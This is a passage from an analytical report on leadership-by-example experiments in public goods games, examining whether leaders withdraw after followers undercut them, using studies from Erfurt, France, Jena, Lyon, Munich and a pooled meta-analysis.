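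The leaders' predictions suggest a less emotional explanation. Leaders gave about as much as they expected their followers to give, and towards the end they gave more than that. Eisenkopf and Kölpin describe these leaders as almost perfect conditional cooperators and cite a 2012 study by Teyssier with the same result. A leader who matches what they expect from followers behaves much like the copying leader described earlier, and can cut back every round without wanting to protest or get even.

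A leader who has merely become pessimistic still gives less in response to being undercut, because the followers' shortfall lowers what the leader expects them to give. But this leader should give more again on learning that the followers are about to do so, whereas a resentful one might refuse. The late rounds are also evidence against resentment, because leaders who gave more than they expected to receive from followers knew they would probably end up behind.

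I don't think this settles the matter in favour of pessimism, because people may match what they expect from others to avoid being the sucker. A stricter test would be to compare leaders who held the same expectation and see whether those whose followers had let them down more gave less. The Erfurt data are sufficient for this comparison, but the working paper does not make it.

Leaders who cut back in the final round could simply have been protecting their earnings. Each follower gives an estimated 0.34 tokens more for every token the leader gives, so a token costs the leader about 0.19 on balance, and no later round remains in which to recover it. In the second-to-last round, a token would also raise each follower's next contribution by 0.19, which is just enough to cover its cost. In earlier rounds, giving is profitable. On these estimates, leaders who cut back in the middle of the game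 therefore gave up money, though they may have misjudged how their followers would respond.

Resentment would have to be strong to justify that sacrifice. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model, a leader whose followers match 85% of each contribution prefers to keep giving unless being one token behind feels worse than losing 2.8 tokens. As before, this assumes that followers would give nothing if the leader gave nothing, so it overstates how much the leader would lose by stopping. Even so, the model shows why a gap of 1.63 tokens is not an obvious reason to quit.

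Contributions also fell in the groups without a leader, where nobody had the leader's particular grievance. The question is whether they fell less. The trend lines that Gächter and Renner fitted to their groups allow a rough check, since a line of this kind always passes through the average of the data. Working backwards from the lines and the overall averages gives these figures:

| Groups | First round (arithmetic) | Average of rounds 2–10 (arithmetic) | Drop |
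|---|---|---|---|
| With a leader | 12.5 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Without a leader | 11.4 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

Groups with a leader began about a token higher than groups without one, then averaged almost a token lower. This is the best support I can find in Gächter and Renner's results for their reading, because it suggests a decline beyond the ordinary one. But three quarters of the players in the groups with a leader were followers, and the figures don't separate their cutbacks from the leaders'. These groups also had more room to decline. And with only 12 groups of each kind, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

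The average is also hard to interpret because there were only twelve leaders. It could decline smoothly even if a few leaders quit while several carried on, and a single leader dropping from 15 tokens to nothing would lower it by 1.25. Every leader gave at least 5 tokens in the first round, but in the last round at least three gave 5 or less, while at least four still gave 12 or more. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data, which include the Erfurt groups, leaders cut back no more than followers did.

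Gächter and Renner's practical advice does not depend on the motive. They argue that good leaders need to be "thick-skinned" and must resist the temptation to give less when followers fail to keep up. The calculations above support this advice financially, at least until the final rounds.

### The published version and the missing companion

Gächter and Renner published the article in 2018 under a new title, *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas*. Its abstract repeats the main findings from the 2014 version almost word for word. Leaders strongly influence how their groups begin, and followers later pay more attention to one another. Neither abstract mentions the leader's curse or withdrawal. Eisenkopf and Kölpin cite the published article for the leader's curse and for the finding that leaders match their expectations, so both findings seem to have remained after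 the revision. They also list the article among the studies that found no clear benefit from having a leader. The averages and weights given here come from the 2014 version.

Gächter and Renner left the fuller analysis of the leader's curse to a companion paper, for which they had run a series of experiments. They dated the paper, *The Leader's Curse*, 2006, but still listed it as "in preparation" in 2014, and it does not appear to have come out since. The evidence therefore lacks the experiments meant to explain why leaders fall behind, and perhaps what they do about it. However, the University of Nottingham (2018) announced on publication of the 2018 article that researchers could access its data through ReShare, an online data archive. They could use the data to compare disappointed leaders with luckier ones among the original twelve.

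## Contributing one after another: how the leader's influence fades along a line and when the lead rotates

In the Erfurt experiment, the same player led for all ten rounds, and the three followers decided at the same time. If players contribute one after another, everyone except the last sets an example for somebody, but each player has fewer people left to influence than the one before. If the lead also rotates, no player earns less than the others in every round, so nobody has the lasting grievance that Gächter and Renner attribute to leaders.

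*Does contributing sequentially increase the level of cooperation in public good games?* (Masclet and Willinger, 2006) reports a French experiment that made both changes at once. In it, 252 students in Rennes and Montpellier played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four or eight. Each player received 10 tokens per round, and the return per token was 0.5. *The economics of the telethon* (Masclet, Willinger and Figuieres, 2007) analyses the same data further, and *Vanishing leadership and declining reciprocity in a sequential contribution experiment* (Figuieres, Masclet and Willinger, 2012) is the final published version.

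### Does the order matter if nobody can see?

Some groups played the ordinary no-leader game. In the others, players contributed one at a time, in a random order that the computer changed each round. Half of these versions let players see every earlier contribution in the round, and half hid them. The hidden versions were included because order alone can affect behavior. In experiments where players take from a shared stock, those who move first tend to take more, even if later players can't see what they took.

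| Version | Average contribution, groups of four | Average contribution, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No-leader game | 4.09 | 4.20 |
| In turn, contributions hidden | 4.24 | 3.37 |
| In turn, contributions visible | 5.25 | 5.03 |

Players gave more when they could see earlier contributions than when these were hidden, though the difference was only marginally significant in groups of four (p = 0.09), compared with p = 0.04 in groups of eight. Masclet and Willinger conclude that order alone has no effect, since contributions in the hidden version did not differ significantly from those in the no-leader game.

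That conclusion is convincing for groups of four, where the averages are almost the same. In groups of eight, players gave 0.83 tokens less in the hidden version than in the no-leader game, and 0.83 tokens more in the visible version. Neither difference was significant, and six groups of eight in each version are too few to show that order has no effect in large groups, or that players in them give more in a visible line than with no line.

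Over the 15 rounds, contributions fell in every version except the groups of eight with visible contributions, where they barely changed. In the groups of four with visible contributions, they fell even though everyone took turns contributing first and last. A group's giving can therefore fall without a permanent leader who tires of giving more than the followers.

### From the front of the line to the back

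The next table gives average contributions by position, calculated from Masclet and Willinger's estimates. The estimates account for differences between individual players, so the table's figures differ slightly from the raw averages. In groups of eight with visible contributions, the raw averages were 6.3 tokens for the first player and 3.4 for the last.

| Position | Four players, visible | Four players, hidden | Eight players, visible | Eight players, hidden |
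|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 | – | – | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 6 | – | – | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 7 | – | – | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 8 | – | – | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The 5.6 for the third player in the visible groups of eight is based on a corrected estimate. The paper prints the estimate without a minus sign, but the eight positions average the expected 5.0 tokens only if it is negative.

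In all 12 groups with visible contributions, students gave more on average when they were first than when they were last, and overall they gave nearly twice as much. Only 6 of the 14 groups with hidden contributions showed the same pattern, about what chance would produce. The difference when contributions were visible can't be due to generous people choosing to go first, because the order changed every round.

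In groups of four, the later players gave on average 77% of what the first player contributed, close to the 79% in ordinary leader games. The first player earned about 14.1 tokens per round and the last about 17.2. The average player in the no-leader game also earned 14.1, so going first did not reduce earnings by that comparison, whereas the Erfurt leaders earned less than players without a leader. In groups of eight, the first player earned 23.8 tokens, compared with 22.6 in the no-leader game.

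### What "vanishing leadership" means

Figuieres and colleagues use "vanishing leadership" to mean that the urge to set an example weakens within a round as fewer players remain to be influenced. This differs from withdrawal, which happens from one round to the next.

The payoffs alone would give players a reason to behave this way. Each token in the pot returns 0.5 to its giver, who therefore breaks even only if later players respond by adding one more token in total. In a group of four, the first player needs an extra third of a token from each of the other three. The second needs half a token from each of the two remaining players, and the third needs a full token from the last. The last player has nobody to influence and loses half of every token given.

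Masclet and colleagues attribute the decline to fading leadership and not to fading reciprocity. They tested whether players near the back were less willing to return the generosity they had seen, perhaps because the pot was already large and free riding was tempting. They found that players' response to the average contribution of those ahead of them did not change significantly along the line. Each extra token in that average raised a player's own contribution by an estimated 0.27 tokens or so in groups of four and 0.17 in groups of eight.

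The test is too imprecise to show whether the response declines along the line. In groups of four, the estimated response was 0.29 for the second player, 0.42 for the third and 0.16 for the last, but the margins of error are wide enough that a substantial drop is possible. The 2012 paper's title also refers to "declining reciprocity", although its abstract reports only that leadership fades.

The players in fourth place provide better evidence. They had seen three contributions, which averaged 5.9 tokens in groups of four and 6.1 in groups of eight. In groups of four, the fourth player was last and gave 3.3 tokens. In groups of eight, the fourth player still had four people behind and gave 5.7. Since the earlier contributions were so similar, having an audience of later players can explain the difference more easily than reciprocity can.

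The first player does not seem to have earned back the cost of setting an example within the round, though. If each player gives 0.27 tokens more for every extra token in the average contribution of those ahead, an extra token from the first player in a group of four leads the second to give 0.27 more, the third 0.17 and the fourth 0.13. The total is 0.58 tokens, but the first player needs a full token to break even. In groups of eight, the total is about 0.54. The average response per later player in groups of four is only 0.19 tokens, despite a matching rate of 77%, so most of what later players gave was not a response to the first player's example in that round.

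These estimates hold each player's previous contribution fixed, so they may miss part of the influence that builds up over several rounds. Allowing for that raises the slope to about 0.25, still below the break-even value of one third. The calculation also leaves out any influence on whoever goes first in the next round. First players may have hoped for a stronger response than they got, or given for reasons other than money.

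Masclet and colleagues proposed one such reason. In their model, players feel uncomfortable when they depart from the contribution they consider right, and what they consider right depends partly on what they have just seen:

ideal contribution = (1 − θ) × personal standard + θ × average contribution of earlier players

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1. The first player has seen no contributions and so relies on the personal standard alone, but knows that giving more will raise everyone else's ideal. Later players have fewer people to influence. If the first player gives less than the personal standard, later players' ideals fall too, and contributions decline along the whole line. This resembles the spiral that Fischbacher and Gächter found across rounds, but it happens within a single round. A simple dislike of inequality doesn't predict this pattern. Masclet and colleagues show that in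 a two-player version, such a dislike makes both players give everything or both give nothing.

### Longer lines and hidden positions

The model also predicts that people give more in longer lines, because an early player can influence more people. The experiment did not confirm this. In the introduction to the first version of the paper, Masclet and Willinger write that longer lines reduce contributions, but their own tests found no significant effect of group size in any version of the game. Masclet and colleagues and Figuieres and colleagues also report no significant effect. The 2012 article lists the same numbers of players as the first version, so the discrepancy comes from the sentence in the introduction, not from new data. When contributions were visible, players in groups of eight gave 5.03 tokens on average and those in groups of four gave 5.25, a small difference given how few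 groups there were.

A leader's influence can also fade when players reason ahead. Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, studied groups of four in which each player either gave all 10 tokens or kept them, and each token given paid 0.75 to every member. If everyone gives, each player earns 30 tokens. But a last player who has seen the other three give can earn 32.5 by keeping the tokens. A third player who foresees this earns 25 by keeping and 22.5 by giving, so also keeps. The same reasoning applies to the second player and then the first, so nobody gives.

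In theory, hiding players' positions can prevent this unravelling. Players who see a contribution but don't know how many people are behind them may give to avoid setting off a chain of refusals. Anwar and Georgalos tested this with 96 students at Lancaster University and found that groups gave most when players did not know their position and saw only the decision just before theirs. But only about a quarter of participants behaved as the theory of selfish players predicts. Most were conditional cooperators or altruists, which may be why cooperation did not collapse when players knew their positions.

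### Do first players react to the previous round?

The French results by position are averages over all 15 rounds, so they can't show whether first players cut back over time. There is indirect evidence in the 2007 analysis, where Masclet and colleagues report that first players, who had no current contributions to go on, responded to the group's average contribution in the previous round. Later players paid little attention to that average once they could see contributions in the current round.

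First players therefore behaved somewhat like the copying leader described earlier, who gives less after a disappointing round. They could have been pessimistic about the others or resentful, and the analysis does not separate the two. The same response could also raise contributions, since a generous round should encourage whoever goes first in the next. Masclet and colleagues do not report the size of the response, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline in groups of four it could explain.

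### Taking turns as leader

If leaders give up because they always earn less than their followers, taking turns should help. In the four-player example from the beginning, a permanent leader is 16.8 tokens behind each follower after four rounds. If each player leads once and everyone behaves as before, all four finish with 120.44 tokens. Each round's leader still earns less than the followers but makes up the difference in the rounds spent following.

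Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006; journal version 2007) compared fixed and rotating leaders in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*. Their groups of four played 16 rounds with 25 tokens each and a return per token of 0.4. Having a leader raised contributions, but rotating the position made no significant difference. If the leader's curse were the main thing keeping contributions down, rotation should have clearly raised them.

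In later pooled estimates, Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that groups whose leader changed gave 13 to 17 percentage points less of their tokens than groups with a fixed leader. This is a large difference, since groups with a leader gave about half of their tokens on average. Leaders themselves gave about 14 points less, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for other differences between studies.

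The pooled estimate seems to compare studies with rotating leaders to other studies with fixed ones, so differences in participants or instructions could account for the gap. In one of the regressions that allow for differences between studies, the variable for rotation drops out, which happens when a variable doesn't vary within any study. Güth and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the two arrangements within one experiment. They found no significant difference, though that doesn't prove that rotation has no effect.

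Rotating leaders might still plausibly give less than permanent ones. A permanent leader who gives 20 tokens for several rounds in a row builds a record that followers can rely on. In the calculation based on the Erfurt estimates, a leader who switched from 5 tokens to 20 needed three rounds to come out ahead. A rotating leader hands over after the first of those rounds, so the switch is worthwhile only if the next leaders keep giving 20, and players who did not bear the initial cost share any benefit.

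Rotation also exposes every group to its worst leader. Suppose that one player in each group of four gives nothing when leading, that followers copy the leader, and that the other leaders repeat what the group gave in the previous round. Contributions then fall to zero in a quarter of the groups if a permanent leader is drawn at random, but in all of them within four rounds if the lead rotates. If the other leaders always give 20 tokens when they lead, rotation produces zero contributions in only one round in four, and the two arrangements do equally well on average.

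The French groups of eight kept their contributions roughly steady for 15 rounds even though they played in a different random order each round, so contributions do not have to collapse when the lead changes. The prospect of soon losing the lead also did not seem to make the first players hold back. They gave 63% of their tokens, compared with 54% for the permanent leaders at Erfurt, although the higher return per token in France may explain the difference.

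## When leaders volunteer: who keeps stepping forward, and at what cost

The random draw at Erfurt made people leaders for all ten rounds, so a disappointed leader could only give less. Where leading is a choice, a disappointed leader can also stop volunteering and become a follower. Either response is a form of withdrawal if followers' low contributions cause it. A leader who gives less lowers the leaders' average contribution, but one who stops volunteering is no longer counted in that average, which may even rise if the remaining volunteers are more generous. Stable contributions among volunteers therefore don't prove that nobody has given up.

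### A leader in almost every round

In *Who are the Voluntary Leaders?*, Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger (2012) had 40 students in Montpellier play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the return per token was 0.5. Whoever contributed first became the leader for that round. If nobody moved within 60 seconds, all four then chose their contributions without seeing one another's.

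Someone volunteered to lead in 191 of the 200 rounds, taking less than ten seconds on average. Leaders gave an average of 12.84 tokens and followers gave 7.18, or 56% as much. In the nine rounds without a leader, players gave an average of 1.36 tokens. Eight of those nine rounds came in the second half of the game, three of them in the final round.

Préget and colleagues estimate that leaders' contributions still fell by about 0.44 tokens per round, and that followers' fell by about 0.39 per round even when the leader's contribution stayed the same. Leadership almost never disappeared, so any leaders who withdrew in Montpellier mostly did so by giving less.

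The students had also filled in contribution tables beforehand, which showed who was a conditional cooperator and who was a free rider. Conditional cooperators led in 6.5 of the 20 rounds on average and free riders in 3.2. In Préget and colleagues' list of each round's leader, conditional cooperators led 53 times in the first ten rounds and 44 times in the last ten, while free riders led 12 times and then 17.

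We would expect this shift if cooperative people tired of leading, but it is small. Leadership also went to the quickest player, so someone who was a second too slow looks the same as someone who had given up. And a free rider could lead by contributing nothing, so having a leader in almost every round doesn't mean that somebody made a sacrifice that often.

### Volunteers compared with imposed leaders

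Rivas and Sutter used the same 60-second rule in Jena for their 25-token game. Across their 17 groups, someone volunteered in 264 of the first 272 rounds. Players gave an average of 15.70 tokens, compared with 10.04 in the game without a leader.

They then tested whether it mattered that these leaders had volunteered. In 14 more groups, the computer chose the leaders, following the order in which players had volunteered in an earlier group. If the third member of the earlier group had volunteered in round five, the third member of the new group had to lead in round five. These groups gave 8.74 tokens per player, slightly less than groups without a leader.

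Rivas and Sutter's estimates imply that volunteers gave about 18.1 tokens and their followers 14.9, while imposed leaders gave 11.8 and their followers 7.7. The difference was 6.2 tokens for leaders and 7.2 for followers. Followers who only partly copy a leader would not raise their contributions by more than the leader does, so most of the difference probably built up over the rounds. A generous volunteer raises the followers' contributions, which makes it easier for the next person to volunteer and give generously.

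Groups with a volunteer in all 16 rounds gave the most. This could mean that regular volunteers keep a group cooperating, or that people are more willing to volunteer in a group that already cooperates. The results from groups with imposed leaders don't settle this, because imposing the order of leaders doesn't reproduce the willingness to lead.

### Fewer and fewer volunteers

A group can have a leader in most rounds even if most of its members refuse to lead. Préget and colleagues cite an experiment by Haigner and Wakolbinger in which one randomly chosen player in each group could decide whether to lead or follow, and only 5 of 18 chose to lead. If all four members of a group had chosen independently at that rate, 73% of groups would still have had at least one volunteer. An experimenter therefore has to ask every member whether they would lead to find out if individuals are giving up.

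In *Endogenous Leadership*, Arbak and Villeval (2006) let leaders volunteer in an experiment with 141 students in Lyon. The students played 30 rounds in groups of three, with new partners each round, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.5. All three first decided whether to volunteer, and volunteers stated how much they would give as leader. If there were several volunteers, the computer drew one at random. The figures in this draft may differ from those in the article published in 2013.

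In the basic version of the game, the share of players who volunteered fell by almost half, from 33% in the first ten rounds to 18% in the last ten. In the sessions for which Arbak and Villeval list offers, the average offer fell by only about a fifth, from 12.30 tokens when the basic version came first to 10.01 when it came last. If the least generous volunteers quit first, those who remained may have cut their offers by more than a fifth.

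The next table compares leaders' earnings in the three experiments. The Lyon figures are Arbak and Villeval's own, and the others are calculated from average contributions.

| Experiment | Leader | Follower | Player without a leader | Earnings if everyone keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montpellier, volunteers | 24.4 | 30.0 | 21.4 | 20 |
| Jena, volunteers | 32.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 25 |
| Jena, imposed leaders | 27.1 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 25 |
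| Lyon, volunteers | 19.5 | 25.8 | 20.8 | 20 |
| Lyon, imposed leaders | 20.1 | 24.7 | – | 20 |

All of these leaders earned less than their followers, which is the leader's curse. But volunteers in Montpellier and Jena still earned more than players without a leader. The comparison is more reliable in Jena because the players without a leader were in separate groups. In Montpellier, the rounds without a leader came late and in groups that were already struggling.

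In Lyon, the average leader earned less than the 20 tokens a player is guaranteed by keeping everything, and so would have done better by giving nothing, even if the followers had then given nothing too. Leaders also did worse over time. In the sessions with the offers above, followers gave 56% of what volunteers offered in the first ten rounds and 37% in the last ten, and leaders needed 50% to break even. Arbak and Villeval conclude that people became less willing to lead as the cost of leading rose.

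People may stop volunteering under these conditions without feeling any resentment. Leading was less attractive because partners changed between rounds, so a leader who raised the followers' contributions in one round would probably not benefit from them in the next. In Montpellier and Jena, volunteers stayed with the same followers and could expect some benefit later.

Letting people volunteer could even lower contributions in Lyon. Groups with a volunteer put 22.9 tokens in the pot, compared with 19.7 in groups with an imposed leader. But only 56% of groups had a volunteer, and the rest put in just 5.5 tokens, so the overall average with volunteering was about 15.3 tokens, less than with imposed leaders. The comparison is rough because the imposed version ran only in the middle ten rounds of some sessions. Still, it shows why the share of people who volunteer matters as much as how generous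 they are.

### Why some people accept the cost

Arbak and Villeval investigated why people wanted to lead by looking at the volunteers who lost the draw, who became followers and could change the amount they had offered. A volunteer who cares about the group should still want to give a similar amount, but one who wanted to influence others, or to profit from being imitated, has less reason to give once another player is leading.

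Of the rejected volunteers, 41% lowered their contribution and 22% raised it. When the leader drawn instead gave more than they had offered, women raised their contribution by 2.7 tokens on average, while men lowered theirs by about 0.4. When the leader gave less, both cut back, men by 6.5 tokens and women by 4.9. Arbak and Villeval suggest that some men valued the role of leader itself and that women cared more about the result for the group. The cases where the leader gave more are better evidence for this, because a rejected volunteer who cuts back after seeing a low contribution may just be a conditional cooperator.

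People volunteered for quite different reasons. Arbak and Villeval sorted most of the participants by how often they volunteered, what they offered and what they gave as followers:

- 26 people volunteered in 44% of rounds and offered 16.9 tokens on average. They also gave 8.5 tokens as followers, about twice the usual amount, and donated more to charity than the others.
- 38 people volunteered in 19% of rounds and offered only 4.8 tokens. They gave little as followers too, so they seem to have led in order to leave the cost to others.
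- Five people offered 18.5 tokens as leaders but gave 1.5 as followers. They may have hoped to profit from followers' generosity, or enjoyed being influential.
- The other 60 fell in between.

People in the first group who still volunteered near the end were probably altruists, since they had seen followers give less and less. Teaching others to cooperate, another motive Arbak and Villeval consider for leaders, has little value when the game is about to end.

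The Lyon experiment also contains some evidence that people refuse to lead because they expect others to undercut them. In one version, players learned before each round whether their two partners had donated more than average to a charity. When neither partner had, players were about 5 percentage points less likely to volunteer, and those who did volunteer offered an estimated 2.8 tokens less. The computer chose the partners at random, so the difference can't be due to generous people being grouped together. Low expectations of followers apparently made people both less willing to lead and less generous when they led, even before those followers had done anything in the game.

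### Voting on whether to have a leader

After round 16 in Jena, Rivas and Sutter let each group vote on whether to allow leaders for the next four rounds, and held a second vote four rounds later. Leaders were allowed only if all four members agreed. Of the 17 groups that had played with volunteer leaders, 7 approved leadership in the first vote and 10 in the second.

Güth and colleagues, whose experiment with fixed and rotating leaders came up earlier, likewise found that only a minority of groups installed a leader. Groups did so more often when the leader could exclude a member for a round. Rivas and Sutter, who reuse the data, report that 8 of 14 such groups kept their leader in the first vote and 9 in the second.

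A group could fail to install a leader even if most of its members wanted one, because all four had to agree. If each member voted yes with 80% probability, independently of the others, all four would agree 41% of the time, the share of groups that approved a leader in the first vote. A single free rider who did not want to look bad next to a generous leader could also block the proposal.

These votes gave permanent leaders a chance to quit. Rivas and Sutter analysed the votes in groups whose leader could exclude members and in groups whose leader could reward them. Leaders were an estimated 8 percentage points less likely than followers to vote for keeping a leader, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The other members' contributions in the first 16 rounds mattered more. People wanted to keep a leader when their group had cooperated, and groups that had contributed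 little tended to reject one.

Leaders with these powers could act against followers who undercut them, so their votes may understate how much an ordinary leader wants to quit. The votes also show that followers can end leadership even when the leader is willing to continue.

### Volunteers in unequal groups

Yu and Kocher's Munich experiment, whose imposed leaders were described earlier, gives the most direct evidence on who stops volunteering. Each group had two low-benefit players, with a return of 0.4, and two high-benefit players, with a return of 0.8. In 24 of the groups, all four players could volunteer to lead in each of the ten rounds, and if several did, the computer picked one at random.

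In the first round, 33% of low-benefit players volunteered, but fewer did so as the game went on. The share of high-benefit players stayed near 40%. A volunteer led in 74% of all rounds, but in only about half of them towards the end. Average earnings per round help explain the difference:

| Player | When leading | When following | In a round without a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-benefit | 23.4 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
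| High-benefit | 34.8 | 40.4 | 28.4 |

Low-benefit players earned no more by leading than they did when nobody led, and far less than when someone else led. A low-benefit leader loses 0.6 on each token they contribute, so to break even they need the three followers to add a total of 1.5 tokens for each of those tokens. Yu and Kocher's estimates suggest that followers added only about one.

A high-benefit leader loses 0.2 on each token given and receives 0.8 for each token followers add, so the leader breaks even if followers add 0.25 tokens for each one the leader gives. Followers added about 0.85, so the leader gained roughly 0.5 per token given.

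High-benefit players profited from leading, but they earned still more by following, so it made sense to wait if someone else was likely to lead. Based on the average earnings in the table, waiting earns more than volunteering when the chance of another volunteer is above 53%. If players volunteered independently at their average rates, the chance that at least one of the other three would volunteer was about 64%. High-benefit players could therefore have held back even if nobody had disappointed them.

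Yu and Kocher did find, though, that leaders were less likely to volunteer again if followers had responded poorly in the previous round. Low-benefit leaders reacted to both kinds of follower, and high-benefit leaders mainly to the other high-benefit player. These results link a leader's next decision to the followers' previous one, a comparison that is missing for Erfurt. They don't reveal the motive, since a poor response could make a leader either resentful or pessimistic. Groups whose followers respond poorly may also differ in other ways.

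Yu and Kocher's imposed leaders could not refuse the role. The low-benefit players among them cut their contributions significantly over the rounds (p = 0.02), while contributions by low-benefit volunteers showed no clear trend. The less committed volunteers seem to have stopped volunteering instead of giving less, which left the more committed to keep the average up.

### Were volunteers exploited more?

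Low-benefit volunteers gave more than imposed low-benefit leaders, but they fell further behind their followers in earnings. The other low-benefit player gave 25% less than an imposed leader and 52% less than a volunteer. High-benefit followers gave slightly more than an imposed low-benefit leader but significantly less than a volunteer, even though they gained twice as much from the pot as the leader did.

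Yu and Kocher describe this as stronger exploitation of volunteers, which is accurate if exploitation means the gap between what leaders and followers give. The gap widened mainly because volunteers gave more than imposed leaders and followers did not match the increase. Followers did not give significantly less in groups with a volunteer than in groups with an imposed leader, so there is little evidence that they decided to take advantage of volunteers.

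Players may instead have disagreed about what was fair. They could think that all four should give the same amount, or that those who gain more from the pot should give more. Followers seemed to prefer whichever rule cost them less. Low-benefit followers gave much less than high-benefit leaders, as if contributions should reflect benefits. But when a low-benefit player led, high-benefit followers responded about as strongly as low-benefit ones, as if benefits made no difference. In groups without a leader, though, high-benefit players gave 146% more than low-benefit ones.

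### An example that costs the leader nothing

Volunteers who give a lot may impress followers because their sacrifice is obvious. Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2011) tested this in *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* by varying how much it cost leaders to set an example. Their leaders were chosen at random and kept the role throughout, so they could give less but could not quit.

Players in the usual game contribute to a shared benefit, but in this experiment they could limit a shared harm. Each member of a five-person group divided 20 tokens between a harmless project and a more profitable one that harmed everyone, as pollution does. Moving one token to the harmless project cost a player a net 0.2 and gave each of the other four 0.1. In one version, leaders paid the same cost as followers. In the other, they received extra money for using the harmless project, which reduced their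 cost to zero. Everyone knew which version they were playing, and all 19 groups played both.

The table shows how many tokens players kept out of the harmful project in the first ten rounds.

| Cost to the leader per token | Leader | Average follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 9.4 | 4.8 |

Leaders set much better examples when doing so was free, but followers behaved almost the same as when it was costly. Followers responded less strongly to free examples, which roughly offset the improvement in leaders' behavior. For each extra token that a leader kept out of the harmful project, followers kept out an estimated 0.20 more when the example was costly and only 0.08 more when it was free.

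Even the stronger response, a slope of 0.20, was too weak for leaders to profit. A leader who bears the cost loses 0.2, and each token from a follower saves the leader 0.1. With four followers, the leader needs a slope of 0.5 to break even, and at 0.20 recovers only 0.08.

The version in which setting an example cost leaders nothing is especially useful for understanding why leaders withdraw, because they could not save money by cutting back. In its first round, 11 of the 19 leaders kept all their tokens out of the harmful project. They then moved towards what their followers were doing, although this hurt the followers and left the leaders' own earnings unchanged. Across both versions, leaders put more into the harmful project after a round in which followers had done so.

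van der Heijden and Moxnes suggest that leaders disliked being behind or were punishing followers. Dislike of being behind can't be the whole reason. In the first ten rounds of this version, leaders would have earned the same as the average follower by putting 5.6 tokens in the harmful project. They put in 10.6, which left them about half a token ahead. Punishment fits that result better, but so does conditional cooperation, since leaders may just have felt that they should do what others did. At least in this version, money was not the reason for cutting back.

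### Paying people to lead

If people stop volunteering because it costs too much, one remedy is to pay them. Cappelen, Reme and colleagues (2016), in *Leadership and Incentives*, compared the no-leader game with three versions in which players could volunteer to contribute first, each with a different level of payment for the leader. A moderate payment increased average contributions, by 63% according to the 2014 working-paper version.

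Paying more than that reduced contributions again. Cappelen and colleagues give two reasons. A large payment attracted more free riders to the role, so leaders set worse examples. It also made the others less willing to contribute, which the researchers call "social crowding-out". An earlier draft, *Leadership and incentives* (2013), describes this as a loss of moral motivation among the rest of the group. A survey found the same effect in the general population, so it does not seem to be limited to the experiment's participants.

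The loss of willingness fits the weaker response to free examples in van der Heijden and Moxnes's experiment. When leaders are well paid, followers can't easily tell whether the leaders contribute out of concern for the group or for the money. Unlike in the other experiment, van der Heijden and Moxnes chose their leaders at random, so payment could not have attracted worse leaders, but followers still responded less to a cheap example.

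The Lyon figures suggest what a moderate payment might be. Volunteers there earned 1.3 tokens less than players in groups without a leader and 6.3 less than followers. If nobody else changed their behaviour, a payment of 2 tokens would leave leaders better off than players in groups without one, but followers would still earn more and could see that the leader was giving something up. A payment of 7 tokens would make leading the best-paid position and give free riders a reason to compete for it. Eisenkopf and Kölpin list Cappelen and colleagues' experiment among those in which leaders ended up worse off than followers, so the moderate payment in that experiment does not seem to have removed the leader's disadvantage completely, at least not in every version.

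## Do leaders cut back faster than followers? The pooled data

The Erfurt experiment had only 12 leaders, too few to tell a general habit from the choices of a few unusual people. Two meta-analyses combine the results of many leader games. Eichenseer, the source of the 79% matching rate in earlier examples, used the averages reported in earlier papers. He also found that leaders usually end up no worse off than the average player in a game without a leader. Eisenkopf and Kölpin collected the original data and reanalysed the individual decisions. Only their analysis can track leaders and followers from round to round, so this report relies mostly on it to judge whether leaders give up.

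### Fourteen experiments in one data set

Eisenkopf and Kölpin searched for studies in early 2020 and found 48. They kept the 20 in which the experimenters drew a leader at random and the groups stayed together throughout. They obtained usable data for 14 of these, including the Erfurt experiment and the imposed leaders from Jena and Munich. The pool excludes leaders who volunteered, so it can't show whether disappointed people stop volunteering.

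The comparison of leaders with followers uses 248 groups with a leader, from all 14 studies. The article describes its data as 14 studies with 369 groups, but those groups come from the 11 studies that ran the game both with and without a leader.

| Player | Average contribution, % of starting tokens | Earnings per starting token (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 59.6 | 1.22 |
| Follower | 47.8 | 1.33 |
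| Player in the no-leader game | 37.9 | 1.23 |

The published article and the 2021 working paper by Eisenkopf and Kölpin report the same contributions. These imply a matching rate of 80%, almost identical to Eichenseer's figure. Under the payoff formula for four players with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, these average contributions would earn the leader 24.3, a follower 26.7 and a player without a leader 24.5. Leaders would therefore earn well below what their followers earn, but about as much as people who play without a leader.

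### Where leaders came out ahead

That calculation treats all the experiments as the same game. The article also lists average contributions for each study, so we can repeat the calculation with each study's own group size and return. The next table does this for ten comparisons, scaled to 20 starting tokens. It omits Munich, where returns were unequal, and a Norwegian experiment built around a shared harm. One of the Hamburg rows comes from an experiment by Eisenkopf and Walter, discussed again below.

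| Experiment | Players, return | Leader | Follower | Player without a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg | 4, 0.4 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 24.2 |
| Erfurt | 4, 0.4 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Aachen | 4, 0.4 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| Jena, Güth and colleagues | 4, 0.4 | 24.5 | 26.9 | 24.8 |
| Jena, imposed leaders | 4, 0.4 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Konstanz | 3, 0.5 | 24.6 | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| Hamburg, small groups | 3, 0.5 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 23.8 |
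| Hamburg, Eisenkopf and Walter | 3, 0.5 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Hamburg, large groups | 6, 0.5 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
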